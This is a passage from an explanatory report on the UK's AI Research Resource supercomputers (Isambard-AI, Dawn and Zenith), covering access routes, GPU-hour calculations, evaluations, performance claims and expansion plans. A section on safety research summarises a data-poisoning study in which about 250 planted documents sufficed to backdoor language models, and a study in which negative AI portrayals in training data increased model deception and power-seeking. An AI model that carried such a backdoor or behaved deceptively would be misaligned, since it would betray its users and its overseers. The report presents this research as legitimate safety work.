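| AI for Science | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | 6 months | Isambard-AI or Dawn | closed by summer 2026 |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | Isambard-AI only | closed 17 July 2026 |

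Rapid Access is for small and medium-sized companies developing AI products. In its notice, also titled *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI promises weekly reviews and access within two weeks.

The Innovator route had a budget of 2 million GPU hours, enough for between 13 and 40 projects. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. Each had to review about five, and anyone who missed the deadline had their own application disqualified. To stop applicants marking down their rivals, UKRI divided them into pools so that no one's scores could affect their own ranking. Applicants who had not already used a smaller award had to show in the first month that their work could scale up, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU hours.

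AI for Science had 8 million hours for fields such as fusion, medical research and materials. Two independent experts assessed each application, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. The upper limit for an application would have covered even the Future of Compute panel's quantum chemistry example, which needed 850,000 GPU hours.

Applicants could ask for either machine, but Dawn was poorly suited to the largest awards. A million GPU hours over six months uses about 228 GPUs continuously, which is 4% of Isambard-AI but 22% of Dawn. The next large call, the UK government's *AI open access call*, took over the Innovator route's subject matter and offered up to 8 million GPU hours, only on Isambard-AI. By then, only the smaller routes offered both machines.

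### What 10,000 GPU hours amount to

A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours is enough to run an average of 4.6 GPUs for three months (about 2,190 hours), slightly more than one node at either site. If a project could use a whole machine, the award would last 1.8 hours on Isambard-AI (10,000 divided by 5,448 GPUs) or 9.8 hours on Dawn (10,000 divided by 1,024 GPUs).

A GPU hour in Bristol does more computing than one in Cambridge, so the 1.8 hours and 9.8 hours are not directly comparable. If the GPUs' 18% difference in peak 16-bit speed held in practice, a job that takes 10,000 GPU hours in Bristol would take about 11,800 in Cambridge. If the 2.3-fold difference in the Linpack test held instead, the job would take about 23,000.

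Dawn's larger GPU memory can reverse the comparison, because a project that needs two GPUs on Isambard-AI to hold its model has both counted against its allocation. But a team that uses its first month to convert CUDA code for Dawn has only two months left to use its hours.

UKRI nevertheless set the same limits for both machines. This made the rules simple, but the same award was usually worth more on Isambard-AI, at least to a team with ordinary Nvidia software. Dawn suited people better if they needed its memory, already had code for Intel's GPUs or could get time there sooner.

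### The users each site had in mind

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed Isambard-AI for people who had rented GPUs in the cloud and might never have used a supercomputer. Traditionally, supercomputer users log in through a command line, submit a job to a queue and wait. The Bristol team expected its users to rely more on notebooks and web tools, and wanted to serve anyone from a person who needs one GPU for an hour to a group that needs thousands for months. These aims are hard to combine, as the limits on interactive use show, because a GPU kept ready for someone's next command can't run jobs from the queue.

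In ai@cam's *New AI Research Resource* (2023), the University of Cambridge invited its own staff and postgraduates to test Dawn on "converged AI and simulation workloads", such as climate models that combine physical equations with neural networks. Both experts and complete beginners could apply. Taylor, StackHPC's chief executive, promised a simpler, cloud-like experience for scientists unfamiliar with supercomputers in *Cambridge University announces Dawn* (2023).

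The two sites were therefore seeking much the same new users. The hardware gives little support to the division in ISC High Performance's *AIRR DAWN*, which presents the machines as complementary, with Dawn suited to language models and climate simulations and Isambard-AI to GPU-intensive work. Isambard-AI is also the faster machine for simulations, and most of Dawn's early projects were in AI. Cambridge's long experience with simulation groups distinguished the sites more than the machines' capabilities did.

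### Priority access for AI safety research

In 2023 the government also promised the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access. The Taskforce was its team for studying the risks of the most advanced AI, including the risk that it could help people with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the UK government repeated the promise in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

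The promise influenced Bristol's funding terms. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description* commits the machine to supporting research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", and names the Taskforce among the public bodies it should serve. The STFC workshop slides of April 2024 list the institute, the research funders and the university as holders of Isambard capacity. On the larger access routes, UKRI and the department reserve the right to pause other users' access for high-priority projects and urgent national needs. There seems to be no public figure for the institute's share, or public record of it displacing other users.

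There is better evidence of actual safety research on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) describes two projects involving the institute, both on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text.

In one, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, where an attacker plants text online in the hope that a developer will train a model on it. The aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the attacker can use later. The team found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes. Researchers had assumed that a larger model would need proportionally more, because it learns from more text. The finding makes the attack look much more practical, since an attacker would not need to control any fixed share of the training data.

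The other project, by Geodesic Research with the institute, tested whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave badly. The team trained models from scratch and added invented news, research articles and fiction that portrayed AI positively or negatively. Negative portrayals led to more deception and power-seeking, and positive ones led to less, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds that the method needs no new algorithms and only slightly affects a model's general abilities, which makes it easy for developers to adopt.

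Outside researchers could not easily have done either study with a commercial model, because both required control of the training data from the start. Training a model this way takes many GPUs, which is a strong argument for giving safety researchers access to a public machine.

No comparable safety project on Dawn seems to be public. The examples Calleja presented in March 2025 were sea-ice forecasting, fusion and early kidney cancer detection. Isambard-AI's size and Nvidia software made it a more natural choice than Dawn for training language models.

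## What use of the machines has shown, and how Zenith replaced Dawn

The government published its first evaluation of the AIRR in November 2026, a few weeks after UKRI stopped offering Dawn to new Gateway users. The consultancy London Economics carried out the study for BIST, and Salmon summarises its findings. The study covers the building of the two machines and their first period of service, probably up to about the end of 2025, since it uses the November 2025 TOP500 ranking.

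London Economics judged the start of the programme a clear success. It called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years government infrastructure usually takes. The comparison is fair but lenient, because both machines missed the dates the government set in 2023.

Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits of the AIRR outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths said it had led to innovations or to new products or services. London Economics also found that staff at the two sites had gained skills and that universities and companies found it easier to work together.

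### What the survey and the £6 estimate can show

The survey is good evidence that users valued the machines, but it can't show how much difference the machines made. Users were judging their own work, and "innovation" could cover anything from a new algorithm to a product on sale. People whose projects went well also had more reason to reply, and it is hard to tell how serious this problem is because Salmon gives no number of respondents or response rate. Some users might have reached the same result on rented GPUs or a university cluster. But many awards last only three months, so a survey this early would miss benefits that take years to appear.

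BIST also runs the programme it paid London Economics to evaluate, which is another reason to want evidence that doesn't rest on users' opinions. The Gateway route could provide some. When UKRI draws lots among applications in the same tier, an evaluator could compare the winners with the losers a year or two later to see whether the winners had published more research or released more software.

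A companion report gives a central estimate of a £6 return for every £1 of UK public spending on AI computing. At that rate, the roughly £350 million for the AIRR's machines would bring benefits of about £2.1 billion. Most of those benefits can't have occurred yet, because the full AIRR has been in service for little more than a year, so the estimate must depend heavily on forecasts and on assumptions about what researchers would have done without the machines.

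London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK's national supercomputer* (2026) estimated the benefits of ARCHER2, a general-purpose machine in Edinburgh, at over £4.2 billion across five years, or £8.30 per £1 of public funding. UKRI, which funds ARCHER2, commissioned that study too. The study drew on a much longer record, but any such estimate still depends on how much credit is given to the computer and how much to the researchers, their data and their laboratories. Together, the estimates make it plausible that public supercomputers repay their cost, but the gap between £6 and £8.30 is too uncertain to show which was the better investment.

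### Why capacity was enough at first

London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied, but that signs of a shortage were appearing. It linked these signs to new allocations, particularly through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that gives start-ups investment and computing time.

This could change so quickly because a few large awards can fill the AIRR much faster than hundreds of small ones. If all 414 university projects had held full Gateway awards of 10,000 GPU hours, they would have needed about 4.1 million hours, which Isambard-AI can supply in about 32 days. The AI for Science call alone offered 8 million hours, or about two months of the entire machine.

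The early balance between supply and demand was also partly a result of UKRI's limits on awards. In autumn 2025, a group that wanted a million GPU hours could not request them through Gateway or Rapid Access.

### Reconciling the counts of projects and users

The public counts of projects and users cover different machines and periods.

| Date | What the count covers | Projects | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
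| March 2025 | Dawn, early access | 65 | 140 |
| Probably late 2025 | Universities, both machines | 414 | not given |
| January 2026 | Dawn | over 350 | not given |
| February 2026 | AIRRPortal, both machines | about 900 | about 2,000 |
| Summer 2026 | Isambard-AI, after one year | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |

The Dawn figure for January 2026 comes from the government's announcement of new funding for Cambridge, reproduced in insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge*. If the portal's 900 projects include all of Dawn's, Dawn had nearly two-fifths of AIRR projects but only 16% of the GPUs. This would be consistent with Dawn being used mainly for small awards. But the Dawn count may include projects that began before the portal existed, so its share could be lower.

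Isambard-AI had twice as many users in summer 2026 as the portal had for both machines in February. Growth over those months probably explains part of the difference. Isambard-AI also has users from outside the national calls, because the University of Bristol and the AI Security Institute have had their own shares of its capacity.

Another possible explanation is that Bristol is counting training courses, large research groups or everyone who has ever had an account, because Isambard-AI had about four people per project, compared with about 2.2 on Dawn in March 2025 and again on the portal in February 2026. GPU hours used would be a better measure of activity than any of these counts, but neither site seems to have published a total.

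### Examples of research

Isambard-AI's clearest scientific result so far is probably the AI Security Institute's data-poisoning study. Dawn's most complete success, the neutron simulations of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), was more technical.

Researchers have also used Dawn to work on personalised cancer vaccines, which train a patient's immune system to recognise parts of their tumour. The immune system responds to only some of a tumour's many possible targets. The researchers are building AI tools to predict which targets will work, so that doctors could design each vaccine faster. In January 2026 the government described this as work in progress.

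Sea-ice forecasting was another of Dawn's early projects, and it has since produced one of the first reported results from Zenith. According to the University of Cambridge, the AI system IceNet can forecast Arctic sea ice months ahead better than traditional models. The Alan Turing Institute, the British Antarctic Survey and the Arctic University of Norway retrained it on Zenith and made it more accurate, though Cambridge does not say by how much. Better forecasts would help ships navigate safely and help scientists track animals that migrate across and under the ice.

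### From Dawn to Zenith

The government announced the £36 million for Cambridge on 26 January 2026, in DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026). The resulting system, Zenith, is a new machine at the same site as Dawn, since it has its own servers, processors, GPUs and login nodes. Some early descriptions treated it as an expansion of Dawn. Dell spoke of putting AMD's MI355X GPUs "into the DAWN supercomputer", and as late as June National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* called Zenith the upgraded version of Dawn.

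In *Zenith*, the University of Cambridge's computing team says the June launch followed 18 months of intense work. Cambridge therefore began work on the machine around the end of 2024, just before the UK-wide call for early access to Dawn gave most British researchers their first chance to apply.

Zenith entered early access in August 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Each node has eight GPUs, and each GPU has 288 GB of memory, more than twice as much as one of Dawn's and three times as much as one of Isambard-AI's. One GPU could hold a language model of about 140 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter.

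The university does not seem to have published Zenith's total number of GPUs, but the TOP500 ranking allows a good estimate. It lists Zenith with 156,672 cores, including the 256 compute units in each GPU. Each node has 2,176 cores by this count, so the test ran on 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs. The whole machine may be slightly larger, since Isambard-AI's test left out some of its nodes.

### What "sixfold" measures

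The official claim was that the money would increase the "power" of the Cambridge centre sixfold. ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK's most powerful supercomputers* called this a sixfold increase in Dawn's "power capacity". By the launch, according to National Technology News, the companies were saying that Zenith's chips gave six times Dawn's performance.

The table compares the two machines, assuming that Zenith has 576 GPUs. The 16-bit speeds are the manufacturers' theoretical peaks, without sparsity.

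| Measure | Dawn | Zenith | Zenith divided by Dawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,024 | 576 | 0.6 |
| Total GPU memory | 131 TB | 166 TB | 1.3 |
| Linpack score (64-bit) | 19.46 petaFLOP/s | 34.77 petaFLOP/s | 1.8 |
| Theoretical peak (64-bit) | 53.85 petaFLOP/s | 46.16 petaFLOP/s | 0.9 |
| 16-bit peak | 0.86 exaFLOP/s | 1.4 exaFLOP/s | 1.7 |

None of these ratios is close to six. To score six times as much as Dawn on Linpack, Zenith would need about 1,900 GPUs, more than three times the number in the test. TOP500 (2026) lists the same score for Zenith and Sunrise, a machine that Cambridge developed with the UKAEA for fusion research, but even together the two are only 3.6 times as fast as Dawn.

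The figure most likely comes from comparing single GPUs at different precisions. AMD's GPU has a peak of about 5 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and Intel's has a peak of 0.84 in 16-bit, the lowest precision at which it can speed up training. The ratio is almost exactly six. If so, "sixfold" describes what a user might gain per GPU by also switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. For ordinary 16-bit training on the whole machine, "slightly less than double" would be more accurate.

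The AIRR shares Zenith with another funding programme, the National Compute Resource, according to Cambridge's guide. There seems to be no public figure for how they divide the time. Even if the AIRR had the whole machine, replacing Dawn with Zenith would raise the programme's total 16-bit speed by only about 9%, because Isambard-AI provides so much of it.

The change matters more for people with small awards, because a 10,000-hour Gateway award can now cover more computing in Cambridge than in Bristol. Zenith's GPUs are rated at about 2.5 times the speed of Isambard-AI's at 16 bits, and are 1.4 times as fast per GPU on Linpack.

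### Moving from Intel to AMD

AMD's software for programming its GPUs is called ROCm. PyTorch programs written for Nvidia GPUs generally run on Zenith without changes, according to the Cambridge guide, because PyTorch uses the same names for AMD's devices as for Nvidia's. This removes one of the obstacles newcomers faced on Dawn. People who adapted their programs to Intel's version of PyTorch may have to undo some of that work.

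Users still have to do much of the setup themselves. They must install AMD's build of PyTorch and their other Python packages, because Cambridge provides no central set. Those who compile their own code have to do so specifically for AMD's GPU. The login nodes have a different architecture from the rest of Zenith, so the guide recommends interactive jobs for development, and these use up GPU hours. The common PyTorch launcher torchrun works only within a single node, so anyone training on more than eight GPUs has to use a different one. Programs written directly in CUDA still need converting.

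### Whether Dawn still runs

UKRI removed Dawn from the Gateway call and added Zenith on 15 October 2026. In July, the University of Cambridge had described both machines as part of the AIRR. *AI Research Resource* (2026) still named Dawn as the Cambridge machine in August, when the government added AMD to its list of partners. The current version names only Isambard-AI and Zenith, though Intel is still a partner.

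Dawn still seems to be running. Cambridge's Zenith guide lists it as a service users can log in to, and neither the university nor the government appears to have announced a closing date. AIRR projects that began just before the change could last until January 2027. After that, the natural users would be Cambridge's own researchers and its other partners. Calleja put the number of people using the university's research computing service at about 4,000 in March 2025, far more than were then using Dawn.

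### Growing the AIRR twentyfold by 2030

In January 2025 the government set a target of expanding the AIRR's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap* followed that July, with more than £1 billion for the expansion.

The size of the target depends heavily on the starting point. When ministers announced it in January, the AIRR had 1,192 GPUs installed. By the time of the roadmap in July it had 6,472, and Salmon reports the commitment as 20 times the size "then". In 16-bit speed, 20 times the January capacity is about 20 exaFLOP/s, and 20 times the July capacity is about 125 exaFLOP/s. Isambard-AI and Zenith together have about 6.8 exaFLOP/s.

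At Zenith's price of £36 million for 1.4 exaFLOP/s, reaching the larger target would cost about £3 billion in new machines, and the smaller one about £350 million. The planned £1 billion could reach the larger target only if the price of computing falls to about a third of what Cambridge paid. Chips are improving fast enough to make this possible by 2030, but new sites would also need buildings and power, which Zenith's price may not include.

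The AIRR is also expanding beyond the two universities' machines. The government updated *AI Research Resource* (2026) on 17 July 2026 to include a call for cloud access, so some users will presumably get their time from commercial data centres. Edinburgh is due to get the next general-purpose national supercomputer, a project that Labour shelved in 2024 and later revived. EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run it, was still choosing a supplier this autumn and expects service to begin in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

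### Is it large enough, and is it the right kind?

Demand may grow faster than the AIRR. Technopolis, another consultancy working for BIST, estimates that the UK uses 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, counted in Nvidia H100s, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031, according to Salmon. That is roughly a thirtyfold increase, so an AIRR that grew twentyfold would cover a smaller share of demand than it does today.

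These forecasts should be treated with caution. Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced computing, but Dawn and Isambard-AI together could supply at most 57 million GPU hours a year, less than 0.2% of the 33 billion. The 15% must therefore refer to something much narrower, perhaps the use reported in its survey, which Technopolis warns probably over-represents people who already use national facilities. Supplying the 1.1 trillion hours would take about 125 million H100s running all year. At 700 watts each, they would draw nearly 90 gigawatts, well above the UK's peak electricity demand. More efficient chips would reduce this a great deal, but the forecast is still more useful as a sign of rapid growth than as a plan.

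The government's *Compute evidence annex* has a more modest forecast. It suggests that public-sector demand could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, which it calls 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. That multiple refers to electricity use rather than speed, and newer machines could provide 20 times the computing with much less than 20 times the power.

Critics disagree about what the extra capacity should be for. *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* (Sherman, 2026) argues that partnerships with AI firms are not enough and that Britain needs its own computing power to build competitive companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* puts the UK's share of the world's computing power at about 3%, or 1.8 gigawatts, and says the country lacks the money, land and energy to compete in training the most advanced models. It would prefer the UK to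 concentrate on using AI throughout society.

The AIRR's record fits the institute's view better. Dawn and Isambard-AI draw at most about 6 megawatts, a third of one per cent of the institute's national total, and hundreds of small projects have used them productively. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) points out that access to computing helps determine who can take part in AI development. A public machine can widen that group without matching the largest companies' computing power. Sherman's concern applies more to start-ups that outgrow their awards, and the pressure from Sovereign AI suggests that some soon will.

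The government also presents Zenith as a way to diversify suppliers, but Nvidia's share of the AIRR's GPUs has risen from 84% to about 90%, because Cambridge replaced 1,024 Intel GPUs with 576 from AMD. Nvidia's share of the AIRR's 16-bit speed, however, has fallen from 86% to 79%. AMD is probably a more useful second supplier than Intel was, since PyTorch users can switch to it more easily. A mix of suppliers protects the UK against one company's prices or shortages, but it does little against a change in American export policy, because all of the AIRR's chips still come from American companies.

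The trade body techUK raises a different objection in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, warning that much important research does not suit the hardware preferred for AI and that the UK should not neglect the scientists who do it. Zenith only partly addresses this. Cambridge designed it for both simulation and AI, but its theoretical 64-bit peak is lower than Dawn's, and researchers whose programs do not run well on GPUs will have to wait for the Edinburgh supercomputer.
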